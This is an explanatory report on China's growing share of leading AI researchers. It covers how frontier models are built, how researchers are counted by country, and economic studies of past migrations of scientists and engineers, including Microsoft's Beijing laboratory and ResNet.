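# China's rise in AI research and the movement of leading AI researchers between companies and countries

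## How frontier AI research is done and how researchers are counted by country

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers design, train and test computer systems that can write, reason, program and do other tasks that used to need a person. The United States and China lead the field. For decades, American universities and companies drew researchers from around the world, including many graduates of Chinese universities. China trained few of the leading researchers of the 1990s, and until about 2020 most of the leading researchers it trained worked abroad. More now stay in China, and since 2024 some senior researchers have left American laboratories for Chinese companies. How much these moves matter depends on what the researchers know that others cannot look up. Counts of each country's leading researchers vary with who is included.

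Nine companies appear often in this history. OpenAI, in San Francisco, makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, builds the Gemini models. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta, which owns Facebook, released the Llama models. The other five are Chinese. ByteDance owns TikTok and runs the chatbot Doubao. Tencent runs the messaging service WeChat and trains the Hunyuan models. Alibaba, an online retail and cloud-computing group, develops the Qwen models. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a hedge fund. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes Kimi.

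### The stages of building a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date, and a frontier laboratory is a company or institute that trains frontier models or models close behind them. These laboratories publish little about how they work, and the fullest public account is of a much smaller model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code, intermediate versions and timings for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. The largest has 32 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The training stages are much the same, though. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek models as products of one very long training run followed by several kinds of further training.

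Building a model starts with data. The Olmo team gathered web pages, computer code and academic papers, removed duplicates, and mixed a training set of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of about 9 trillion. A token is a word or a piece of one. The next and largest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in that text. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this took 9.5 days on 512 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short additional stages, one using data heavy in mathematics and code and the other using data heavy in long documents, brought the total to about 47 days. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it.

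Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant. The Olmo team first had the model imitate sample answers, then showed it pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. These steps took about nine days, a small share of the total, but post-training can matter more than its share of the cost suggests. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it. With newer post-training methods, OpenAI would have reached the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training.

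Engineers also have to keep the machines running. Chips fail, file systems stall, and a crash can waste days of work unless the software has saved its progress and can restart automatically. The outline of *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), which Sam Foreman of Argonne National Laboratory taught in August 2026, allots about 30 minutes to starting a run and about 60 to keeping it going to the end. Larger models bring new problems. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the software it had used for GPT-4. The run needed more chips than one cluster could supply, so engineers had to spread it over several.

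Researchers evaluate models throughout development. Testing every idea at full size would take too much computing, so they train small models, test them, and scale up what worked. But small models often do no better than guessing on tests of mathematics or code, and the differences between two recipes are lost in random variation. Ettinger and colleagues partly solved this by measuring how much probability a small model gave to the correct answer, which improves long before the model answers correctly. They developed their recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the large one. Their estimate of $2.75 million for 56 days of computing covers only that last step, not the research that produced the recipe.

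### What experienced researchers know

Tacit knowledge is unwritten know-how that passes mainly between people who work together, and building models requires a lot of it. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, is an unusual attempt to write some of it down. It describes how the team built SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The team had to restart one training run after a trillion tokens, and some changes that looked promising in small experiments failed at scale. They also warn that adding an archive of scientific papers can make a small model worse, even though the papers seem like excellent data. In post-training, a bug deleted the instructions that set the assistant's role from every example. The test scores looked fine, and fixing the bug did not change them. The team found the bug only because someone asked the model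 to talk like a pirate and it did not.

In the abstract of a CERN lecture, *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, Tunstall says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper.

Some jobs depend on experience more than others. Researchers can learn model designs from published papers. Moonshot AI started Kimi K2 from the published architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba started its first Qwen models from Llama's. Much of the software for splitting a training run across thousands of chips is public too. Experience counts for more in choosing and mixing data, judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at full size, rescuing an unstable run, and post-training. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training is less developed, so they had to find good settings by trial. For one step, they ran four versions side by side for 36 hours, each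 on 256 GPUs. A researcher who has done this before on a similar model can skip some of the trials.

Few people may have this experience. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people with enough chips could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, and that a team training a new model every quarter will improve much faster than one training a new model every year. The contribution list in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) divides the training work into five jobs, from writing the software to emergency debugging, and the same four people appear under all five. One person is responsible for the pretraining data mixture. These are small projects, however. DeepSeek's seven main papers alone have 356 authors, according to the Hoover Institution (2026), and it is harder for any one person to take knowledge elsewhere when many people share it.

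### Published research and company research

Researchers who want to publish usually send a paper to a conference. The best known is the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), which accepts about a quarter of submissions. Most of its reviewers do not know who wrote the papers they review. Accepted papers list the names and employers of everyone who worked on them.

Frontier laboratories often release their research in their own technical reports, which no outside reviewer has approved and which can leave out whatever the company wants to keep secret. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* reports that OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's number of parameters, architecture, training data or training methods. Even companies that release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, disclose little about how they made them. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam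 and Zaman (2026) checked 41 releases against 24 requirements for disclosure about pretraining. The 27 open-weight releases met about five on average. Most gave the amount of training data, but none gave an adequate breakdown of it by subject. DeepSeek's score was 6 for its first three releases in the sample, then fell to 5, 4 and 3.

Much of what a rival laboratory would most like to know is therefore unpublished, and hiring someone who knows it is one of the few ways to get it. Such people may publish nothing for years, so a list of conference authors can miss them.

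### Who is a leading researcher?

Writers use "leading researcher" for at least four kinds of people: those with papers at a selective conference, heads of model programmes in companies, leaders of university groups, and founders of AI companies. These groups overlap, and a person can join or leave any of them over time. "Senior researcher" has a narrower meaning and refers to someone who led a model programme, a research team or a widely used line of work before moving.

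Lin Yue, an invented researcher, takes her first degree in Beijing and her doctorate in California, and by 2018 she is a professor in Boston with ten students. Her name is on her students' NeurIPS papers, so the conference count includes her as a researcher of Chinese origin working in the United States. A list of university group leaders would also include her. In 2021 an American company hires her to run pretraining for its main model. She has more influence on the field than ever, but she publishes nothing, so she drops off both lists. She would now appear only on a list of programme heads, or among the model's contributors if the company names them. In 2025 she moves to Shanghai and founds a company, which puts her on a list of founders. If she publishes a paper with her new staff, the conference count includes her again, now as working in China. Comparing the 2018 and 2025 conference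 counts would then show that she moved to China, but not that she helped build a frontier model in between.

Real careers are just as hard to classify. 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Washington Post article, describes two. Kaiming He, who studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and did his best-known work at Microsoft's laboratory there, is now both a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a scientist at Google DeepMind. Fei-Fei Li is a scientist and a co-founder of the company World Labs.

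Some analysts use companies' own author lists instead. The Hoover Institution traced the affiliations of those 356 DeepSeek authors, and 凤凰网 mentions an Economist analysis of GPT-5's contributors. These lists include staff who never submit to a conference, but they are available only for companies that publish names.

### The conference count

Most figures for the two countries come from a method that MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute in the United States, set out in *America's Got AI Talent* (2020). MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as a sample of roughly the top fifth of AI researchers and determined where they came from, what path they had taken and where they worked. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Carnegie China, a branch of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has since continued the series with the same approach.

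Researchers draw a random sample of accepted papers and look up every author on LinkedIn, personal web pages and other public sources. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, they record the institution and country of each author's first degree, graduate school and present employer. They also record the country of the employer's headquarters, whether the employer is a company or a university, and whether the author is still a graduate student. If an author lists two employers, the email address on the paper determines which one counts. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Someone who works for Tencent in the United States is recorded as working in the United States for an employer headquartered in China. To rank institutions, researchers give each paper one point, split equally among its authors.

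The sample for the 2022 conference was 186 papers with 867 authors. The standard formula for sampling error, 1.96 × √(0.25 ÷ 186), gives a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, which is the figure MacroPolo quotes. The latest edition, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, used AI tools to look up more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors with papers at the 2025 conference, so its sampling error is much smaller. MacroPolo counted accepted papers rather than citations because survey articles attract easy citations and some groups of authors agree to cite one another.

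The data yield three measures. Country of origin is the country where a researcher took their first degree. It stands in for nationality, sometimes poorly. Fei-Fei Li, for example, grew up in Sichuan but counts as American because she took her first degree at Princeton. A country's workplace share is the share of all counted researchers who work or study there. Its stay rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who work there at the time of the count. The following example, with ten invented authors, shows how much these measures can differ.

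| Author | First degree | Graduate school | Works or studies in | Employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | China | China | China | China |
| 2 | China | United States | China | China |
| 3 | China | United States | United States | United States |
| 4 | China | United States | United States | United States |
| 5 | China | United States | United States | China |
| 6 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
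| 7 | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| 8 | India | United States | United States | United States |
| 9 | Germany | Germany | Germany | Germany |
| 10 | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea |

Of the ten people, five are from China and two from the United States by origin, but six work in the United States and two in China. Counting by company headquarters instead of workplace narrows the American lead to five against three, because author 5 works in an American office of a Chinese company. China's stay rate is two out of five, or 40 percent. The rate compares only the first degree with the present workplace, so it counts author 2, who studied abroad and returned, the same as author 1, who never left.

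Readers mix these measures up. 虎嗅网's commentary *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* ("Has Chinese AI Really Overtaken America's?", 2026) analyzes two charts that circulated widely on the Chinese internet that summer. One showed where researchers worked and the other where they had earned their first degrees. Many people had read them as proof that China was ahead in AI as a whole.

Changes over time are even harder to interpret. If author 3 leaves for a job in Beijing, the count by workplace goes from six in the United States and two in China to five and three, and China's stay rate rises to 60 percent. If instead nobody moves, but the next conference also accepts work by five people in China with no degree or job abroad, China has seven of the fifteen authors by workplace and the United States has six. China then leads, with a stay rate of 70 percent, even though no researcher has left the United States.

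Telling the two cases apart requires following the same people over several years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) did this with MacroPolo's original sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, Matt Sheehan, who had worked on the first study, followed up in 2025 on 100 Chinese researchers from that sample who had been at American organisations in 2019. This kind of follow-up records actual moves but leaves out everyone who entered the field after 2019.

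## What earlier migrations of scientists and engineers show, 1933 to 2020

Economists have studied how the moves of earlier groups of experts affected the places they joined or left, which job histories alone do not show. These effects are hard to measure because experts usually choose where they go. A chemist may join a laboratory because its field is already growing, and the field might have done just as well without the chemist. The most useful studies therefore look at events that moved or removed people for reasons unrelated to their research.

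### Jewish chemists in the United States

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. It extended the dismissals to Austria after annexing it in 1938. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traces all 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities. Ninety-three lost their posts, and 26 of them later worked in the United States. The study covers chemistry because chemists patent much of what they invent. Émigré physicists often did secret work, such as building the atomic bomb, and left few patents.

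The American patent office sorts inventions into technology classes. Émigré chemists held patents in 60 of these classes. Another 106 had patents by other German chemists but none by émigrés, and Moser and colleagues used these for comparison. They counted only patents by American inventors, leaving out the émigrés' own. The average rose from 149 patents a year before 1933 to 287 afterwards in the émigré classes, while it rose from 218 to 249 in the comparison classes. The émigré classes gained about 108 more patents a year than the others. After adjusting for the age of each technology, patenting by foreigners and agreements between companies to share patents, Moser and colleagues estimated the difference at 75 patents a year, an increase of 31 percent.

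The émigrés might have ended up in fields that were about to grow anyway. To check, Moser and colleagues looked at what all the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, including those who never reached the United States. Those chemists could not have picked their fields with American prospects after 1933 in mind. This method gave a larger increase, 71 percent, possibly because antisemitism kept émigrés out of the most promising fields in America and so made the simpler comparison understate their effect. When each class is given its own long-run trend, the estimates stay about the same size, but many of the differences for single years are no longer statistically significant.

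Most of the gain came from newcomers. About 58 more American inventors entered each émigré class every year than expected from the comparison classes, an increase of 35 percent. Three quarters of them had never patented in any of the 166 classes. Americans who had already patented in the émigrés' fields did not become more productive and may have become slightly less so.

### What their old colleagues lost

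*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2012) compares how the dismissals and Allied bombing affected the German universities that the scientists left. Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by about 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, while losing a tenth of its facilities lowered it by about 0.05. (A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ.) Losing star scientists did the most harm. The decline lasted, and Moser and colleagues, summarizing this research, attribute it to the weaker scientists whom the departments hired afterwards. Waldinger concludes that people mattered more than buildings, but draws this conclusion only for that period. Laboratories that need thousands of chips may depend more on their equipment.

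However, the scientists who stayed in Germany did not publish less. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no sign that losing good colleagues in their department hurt their work. But doctoral students did worse after their professors left.

Later evidence from American medicine suggests that scientists lose more when they lose a collaborator. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) identified 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and matched their coauthors, 5,267 pairs in all, with coauthors of eminent scientists who had not died. The two groups had similar careers and publication rates before the death. Afterwards, the coauthors of the dead scientists published 5 to 8 percent less on average, adjusted for quality, and their output never recovered.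 The drop was larger for coauthors who worked on closely related topics. It was no larger for coauthors of stars with good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, so the coauthors seem to have lost ideas rather than influence.

### Soviet mathematicians

For decades, the Soviet government restricted its mathematicians' contact with the West, and Soviet and Western mathematicians specialized in different subjects. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper on statistics. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) found that 336 of them went to the United States. Between 1992 and 2008,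 those 336 published an average of 27 papers each, compared with about seven for the average established American mathematician.

Borjas and Doran measured how closely each American mathematician's earlier work overlapped with Soviet mathematics, then compared output before and after 1992. Americans whose work fully overlapped published 0.13 fewer papers a year, relative to those whose work was unrelated. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the average American's output. They were also more likely to move to lower-ranked universities or stop publishing. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the loss, so the total output of American mathematics grew little.

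Neither the chemists nor the mathematicians made established Americans more productive. The chemists' fields grew because new inventors entered them, but mathematics had a more or less fixed number of university posts and journal pages. In 1991, when Soviet émigrés were competing for jobs, 12 percent of new mathematics PhDs in North America were unemployed. An industry that is hiring quickly, as AI has been, has more room for newcomers.

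### Engineers who joined rival companies

Companies also learn by hiring people from competitors, which economists call learning by hiring and usually study through patents. Each patent lists earlier patents that it builds on, so if a company hires a rival's engineer and then cites that rival's patents more often, the engineer may have brought knowledge along. Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. They found that how likely a hire was to transfer knowledge depended partly on the hiring company.

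Patent citations are an imperfect measure of the knowledge that moves with employees. Lawyers and patent examiners add some of them, so a citation does not prove that the inventor knew the earlier work. A company entering a new field may hire experts and cite patents in that field without one causing the other. Companies also do not hire at random. *Markets for Inventors*, a study of IBM, found that the quality of inventors' work affected their chances of leaving. Knowledge can also flow back to the old employer. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* found that semiconductor companies that lost employees became more likely to cite the patents of the companies that hired them. Patents also omit what a company keeps secret or its engineers never write down.

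Court cases can reveal more about a single move. A well-known one concerns Liang Mong-song, who worked as an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for nearly 20 years. He played a key part in its FinFET process, which builds transistors around a thin upright fin of silicon so that they leak less current. According to AppleInsider, he left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for a promotion to head of all its research and development. In July 2011 he joined the chip division of Samsung, TSMC's South Korean rival.

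Samsung then overtook TSMC. In January 2015, TSMC's chairman, Morris Chang, admitted that the company would lose to Samsung in FinFET chips that year. Display Daily's *TSMC Wins Ruling Against Former Executive* describes TSMC's claim that Liang had enabled Samsung to leap ahead to the 14-nanometre generation. Liang won an appeal on the ground that a ban on joining Samsung violated his right to work, but Taiwan's Supreme Court overturned that decision on August 24, 2015, relying on outside experts' analysis of the manufacturing processes. According to CDRinfo, the court barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of the year. It also ordered him not to disclose TSMC's secrets. The defendant was Liang, although some news sites reported that the court had found Samsung guilty of theft. He had already been at Samsung for four years, so a ban of about four months could do little to keep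 his knowledge from the company.

It is harder to say how much Liang contributed to Samsung's progress. PhoneArena's *Court rules that Samsung stole trade secrets from TSMC* reports evidence that the two companies' chips became extremely similar between the 65-nanometre and 14-nanometre generations. But Samsung was already making 45-nanometre chips before Liang joined, so some of the growing similarity may have had other causes. Chipmakers buy machines from the same suppliers and take apart one another's products. Samsung also had the factories, staff and money to use whatever Liang could teach it.

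In 2017 Liang moved again, to SMIC, the largest chip manufacturer in mainland China. Lien and Shen, in *Will Mong-song Liang face another trade secrets lawsuit?*, wrote that his job would be to help SMIC start producing FinFET chips. SMIC's newest process was then 28 nanometres, and it began making 14-nanometre FinFET chips in 2019. That is fast, but SMIC also had large amounts of government money and other sources of know-how. According to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*, TSMC had sued it in 2006 for "massive corporate espionage", alleging that SMIC had copied documents down to the typing errors. They settled during a trial in 2009, eight years before Liang arrived. Liang probably sped up SMIC's progress, but nobody can know how it would have done without him.

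### China's Young Thousand Talents programme

China's government has tried to bring experts home since at least 1994, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences started its Hundred Talent Program. That is the earliest programme listed in *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019). The Thousand Talents Program followed in 2008 for established academics, executives and entrepreneurs. Many of its senior recruits kept their foreign jobs and worked in China part time, which drew the attention of American prosecutors. The government did not publish the recruits' names, so their achievements are hard to measure.

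Young Thousand Talents, a branch for scientists under 40, began in 2010 and required recruits to move to China full time. Each received 500,000 yuan, about $75,000, and a research grant of 1 to 3 million yuan. Ash, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Bootstrapping Science?*, counted 16,190 applicants between 2011 and 2017. The programme selected 3,589, and 3,083 took up their posts. Most were returnees, Chinese researchers who had studied or worked abroad. In 2019 the government renamed the wider Thousand Talents programme and stopped publishing its lists of recruits.

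*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful...?* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared 339 scientists who accepted offers in the program's first four rounds with 73 who declined. The figures below, from Times Higher Education and Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023), describe both groups when they received their offers. The ranking compares them with other early-career scientists in the United States who had Chinese surnames.

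| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Average research grant a year | £3,700 | £25,300 |
| Average rank by papers | Top 15% | Top 10% |

The programme mostly attracted good scientists who did not have their own laboratories. Those who already had one abroad usually stayed there. To measure the effect of returning, Shi and colleagues compared the recruits with scientists who had stayed overseas. HKU Business School (2023), where Wang teaches, says the two groups had earned doctorates at the same universities, in the same fields and in the same period, and had similar early publication records. Over the seven years after their return, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than the scientists who stayed overseas. They were first author less often and last author more often. In these fields, the last author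 usually leads the research group.

In a preliminary draft, Ash and colleagues found no such gain. The recruits they studied published less than matched scientists for about three years, then made up the difference and were roughly level after six. The two studies cover different years and use different comparison groups, so the size of any gain remains uncertain.

### Colleagues, money and knowledge that is not in print

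The gain that Shi and colleagues found came mainly from the grant and research group that recruits received when they moved. Once Shi and colleagues accounted for funding and team size, the recruits published barely more than their peers abroad. The gains were largest in chemistry, the life sciences and engineering, which need expensive laboratories. Mathematicians and theoretical physicists, who need little equipment, did not gain.

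Ash and colleagues found that existing members of a department also published more after a recruit joined, eventually about 0.6 more papers each. The extra papers appeared in good journals, but not in the top tenth. Existing members did not receive more grants, and the increase was larger in big departments, where any extra money would have been spread more thinly. Recruits with foreign doctorates accounted for most of the increase. These findings suggest that existing members learned from the recruits rather than benefiting from extra money.

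Moser and colleagues saw something similar among the 47 inventors who shared patents with the émigré chemists. These inventors had eight patents in total before 1933 and 568 afterwards. More than 80 percent of the 568 were solely in the émigrés' fields, and only 134 were joint patents with an émigré. Some of this growth might have happened anyway, since many of the inventors may have been at the start of their careers.

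Experts who migrate are most useful when they know things that others cannot learn by reading, but they also know which published work is worth reading and how to use it. English translations of many Soviet journals had been available for decades, yet the share of American citations that went to Soviet research roughly tripled after 1990, and the share that went to older Soviet papers rose 40 percent above its earlier trend. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet visitor was able to help because Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

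These effects often take years to appear. American patenting in the émigré chemists' fields did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, and Samsung took the lead in FinFET chips more than three years after Liang joined.

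## Chinese researchers at home and abroad, 1998 to 2022

China's talent programmes tried to bring home scientists who had trained abroad, but some of the most important training in AI took place at an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft announced its Beijing laboratory in November 1998 and set it up next to Tsinghua University. The company planned to invest about $80 million in it over six years (Microsoft, 1998). According to the New York Times article *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024), Bill Gates appointed Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher who later moved to Google, to build the lab. Its researchers worked on speech recognition, computer vision and language, and in 2004 *MIT Technology Review* called it "the world's hottest computer lab".

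The laboratory, now known as Microsoft Research Asia, recruited people early in their careers. It took interns, funded young scholars and helped Chinese universities design courses. In Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* (2018), Baining Guo, who left Intel to join in 1999, says that the researchers kept to a few projects and looked for flaws in one another's ideas. By 2018 its researchers had published more than 5,000 papers. Microsoft counted about 7,000 alumni, probably including interns, since that is many times the permanent staff.

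Many of the laboratory's alumni joined Chinese companies. By 2019 they included Alibaba's chief technology officer, Baidu's president and ByteDance's head of technology strategy, according to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019). Chinese journalists compared the laboratory to the Whampoa Academy, which trained army commanders for both the Nationalists and the Communists. Nearly half of the doctoral students at Chinese universities who won the laboratory's fellowships in 2009 and 2010 have worked overseas since graduating, according to MacroPolo's *The Talent*.

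### The residual network

In 2015, four researchers at the laboratory solved a problem that had limited the size of neural networks. A network for recognizing images passes each picture through a series of layers, each transforming the numbers it receives from the one before. Adding layers usually made a network more accurate. The winner of the main image-recognition contest, which used a collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, had eight layers in 2012 and 22 in 2014. Beyond a certain number of layers, however, adding more made accuracy worse.

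In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) compared two ordinary networks trained on 1.28 million photographs. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94 percent of a separate set of photographs, and the 34-layer network misclassified 28.54 percent. The deeper network also made more mistakes on its training photographs, so overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and then fails on new ones, could not explain its worse results.

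In principle, the deeper network should have done at least as well, because its first 18 layers could do exactly what the smaller network did and the other 16 could pass their input along unchanged. Training did not find even this solution, apparently because ordinary layers have trouble learning to copy their input.

The solution was to do the copying automatically. Suppose x is the input to a small group of layers and H(x) is the best output. Ordinary layers have to learn H(x) from scratch. In a residual network, or ResNet, a "shortcut connection" carries x around the layers and adds it back at the end, so the layers learn only the difference, F(x) = H(x) − x. If a number enters as 5.0 and should leave as 5.2, the layers need to produce only 0.2. If it should leave unchanged, they need to produce zero, which training can achieve by shrinking their weights. The shortcut has no parameters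 and adds almost no computation.

Shortcuts reduced the error of the 34-layer network to 25.03 percent but barely changed that of the 18-layer network, so the method helped where depth had been the problem. The group then trained a 152-layer network and won the 2015 ImageNet contest with a combination of several networks. The combination's top five predictions left out the correct label for 3.57 percent of the images.

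Peter Lee, who then oversaw much of Microsoft's AI research, thought that ResNet probably could not have come from anywhere else at that time. According to TWIML's *On AI in China, with Microsoft Research's Peter Lee*, he thought the idea went so far against accepted wisdom that a more established laboratory in Europe or North America might have dropped it. Young researchers from Chinese universities were also eager to prove themselves. But others were close behind the Beijing group. Highway networks, which another group developed at about the same time, also had shortcuts, though these had adjustable gates that could close, and the networks had not shown better accuracy at more than 100 layers.

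By July 2019, the ResNet paper had 25,256 citations, more than any other paper in any field over the previous five years. MacroPolo points out that this was partly because other researchers could easily add ResNet's shortcuts to their own networks. DeepMind used them in AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself to play the board game Go, and today's large language models also use them.

All four of the paper's authors had earned their degrees in China, including Hong Kong, and none seems to have lived or worked elsewhere before writing it. They had all left Microsoft by 2019. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun joined Megvii, a Chinese company that makes facial recognition systems, and Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, which develops self-driving cars. Kaiming He, the first author, worked at Facebook's AI laboratory in California from 2016 to 2024 and now works at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology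 and Google DeepMind.

Critics say the laboratory helped a rival of the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions* accuses Microsoft of training a generation of Chinese AI experts and of passing on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance. Megvii's hires fit that description. But Microsoft published ResNet as soon as it won the contest, so American companies could use it as quickly as Chinese ones, and Facebook hired its first author.

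It is also hard to know what would have happened without the laboratory. MacroPolo judged that China's AI industry would have developed much later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory. Closing it in 2012 might have had a different effect, because Kaiming He and Sun had by then worked together for three years and might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle or continued at a Chinese company or university. The laboratory probably mattered most in its early years, when its researchers had few good alternatives in China.

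In 2023, Microsoft kept researchers in China off the small teams that had early access to GPT-4, and it has since opened branches of Microsoft Research Asia in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore. According to *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report in The Standard, the company offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or one of three other Western countries in 2024. Only about a third accepted. Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and technology companies instead, where they could do leading research and stay near their families.

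### Baidu and Andrew Ng

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, opened an Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, the first of its kind in China. In May 2014 it hired Andrew Ng as chief scientist. He was a Stanford professor who had helped found Google Brain, Google's deep-learning project, and the online education company Coursera. Ng was born in Britain and grew up in Hong Kong and Singapore, so he was not a Chinese researcher returning home.

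Andrew Ng could work for Baidu without moving to China because the company opened a laboratory in Sunnyvale, California. There it could also hire people who would not have gone to Beijing, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. The laboratory's best-known work was Deep Speech 2, a speech-recognition system that used the same design for English and Mandarin.

Ng resigned in March 2017, after less than three years. By then Baidu's AI group had about 1,300 people, most of whom stayed. Ng gave Baidu credibility with American researchers and probably made them easier to recruit, but the company was already investing heavily in AI before 2014, and no one can say how much he sped up its work. His hiring shows that a Chinese company could attract a leading researcher from the United States a decade before the current wave of moves, though Baidu did not keep him for long.

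### The 2017 plan and the new degree programmes

In July 2017, the Chinese government published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. According to MacroPolo's *China’s AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019), the plan also promised to recruit leading scientists in neural networks, machine learning, self-driving cars and robotics through special channels and with competitive pay. Until then, most government money had gone into training more people rather than giving them reasons to stay.

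China made AI a "special discipline" in 2012, and dozens of universities set up programmes in response. After 2018, Chinese universities added more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes, over 300 of them at the most selective universities, according to *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, a New York Times article on WRAL TechWire. Damien Ma, MacroPolo's managing director, cautioned in the article that many of the programmes taught applications of AI in industry and manufacturing rather than the methods behind chatbots.

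The government was trying to fill ordinary jobs as well as research posts. In 2020, the employment ministry estimated a shortage of more than five million AI professionals, according to VnExpress' *China struggles to fill AI jobs as tech boom intensifies recruitment*. Most of the job advertisements in *China's AI Workforce*, by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, were for junior positions. CSET suggests that employers may find experienced people through personal contacts and referrals instead.

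The dates do not fit well with some observers' view that the plan and the new programmes caused the rise in Chinese research. MIT Technology Review's *China’s path to AI domination has a problem* notes that the number of Chinese authors at NeurIPS grew fastest between 2017 and 2018, and attributes this mainly to universities opening AI programmes. Papers for the 2018 conference were due less than a year after the government published the plan. A student who started a four-year degree in autumn 2018 would not have graduated until 2022, after the deadline for that year's conference. Most of the researchers counted must have trained in older computer science, mathematics and engineering programmes. The plan could have helped sooner by funding research and encouraging companies to hire.

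### The first counts: NeurIPS 2018

MacroPolo began counting NeurIPS authors in 2019, and its longest series goes back to 2009. That year, about 100 authors, or 14 percent, had first degrees from Chinese universities. By 2018, nearly 1,000 did, or about a quarter. The number grew about tenfold, mostly because the conference grew more than fivefold, while the share of authors with Chinese first degrees not quite doubled.

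Most of these authors had left China. MacroPolo estimated that about 2,800 of the 15,616 authors over the decade had first degrees from China and that just over 2,000 of them now worked elsewhere, about 1,700 in the United States. That leaves about 26 percent in China. Because MacroPolo worked from a sample, its estimate of the number abroad could be off by 19 percent in either direction.

MacroPolo looked at every author in the most selective group, the papers chosen for oral presentation. Researchers submitted more than 4,800 papers in 2018, and the conference accepted 1,011 and chose 30 of them for oral presentation. Those 30 papers had 113 authors. MacroPolo's *The AI Race Is Wide Open, If America Remains Open* (2019) reports that 68 of them, or 60 percent, worked at American institutions, though only 29 percent had taken their first degrees in the United States. Ten of the 113, about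 9 percent, were Chinese. Nine were already in the United States, and the tenth was about to start graduate school there. In an earlier analysis of the 2017 oral presentations, Jeffrey Ding similarly found that 14 percent of authors were of Chinese origin and 1 percent were at Chinese institutions.

Chinese researchers made up a much larger share of the wider group. MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) estimated that 955 of the 3,824 authors at the 2018 conference, or 25 percent, were Chinese-born. Of these researchers, 59 percent worked at American institutions and 33 percent at Chinese ones. Nearly 60 percent had gone to graduate school in the United States, and 78 percent of those who did had stayed at American institutions.

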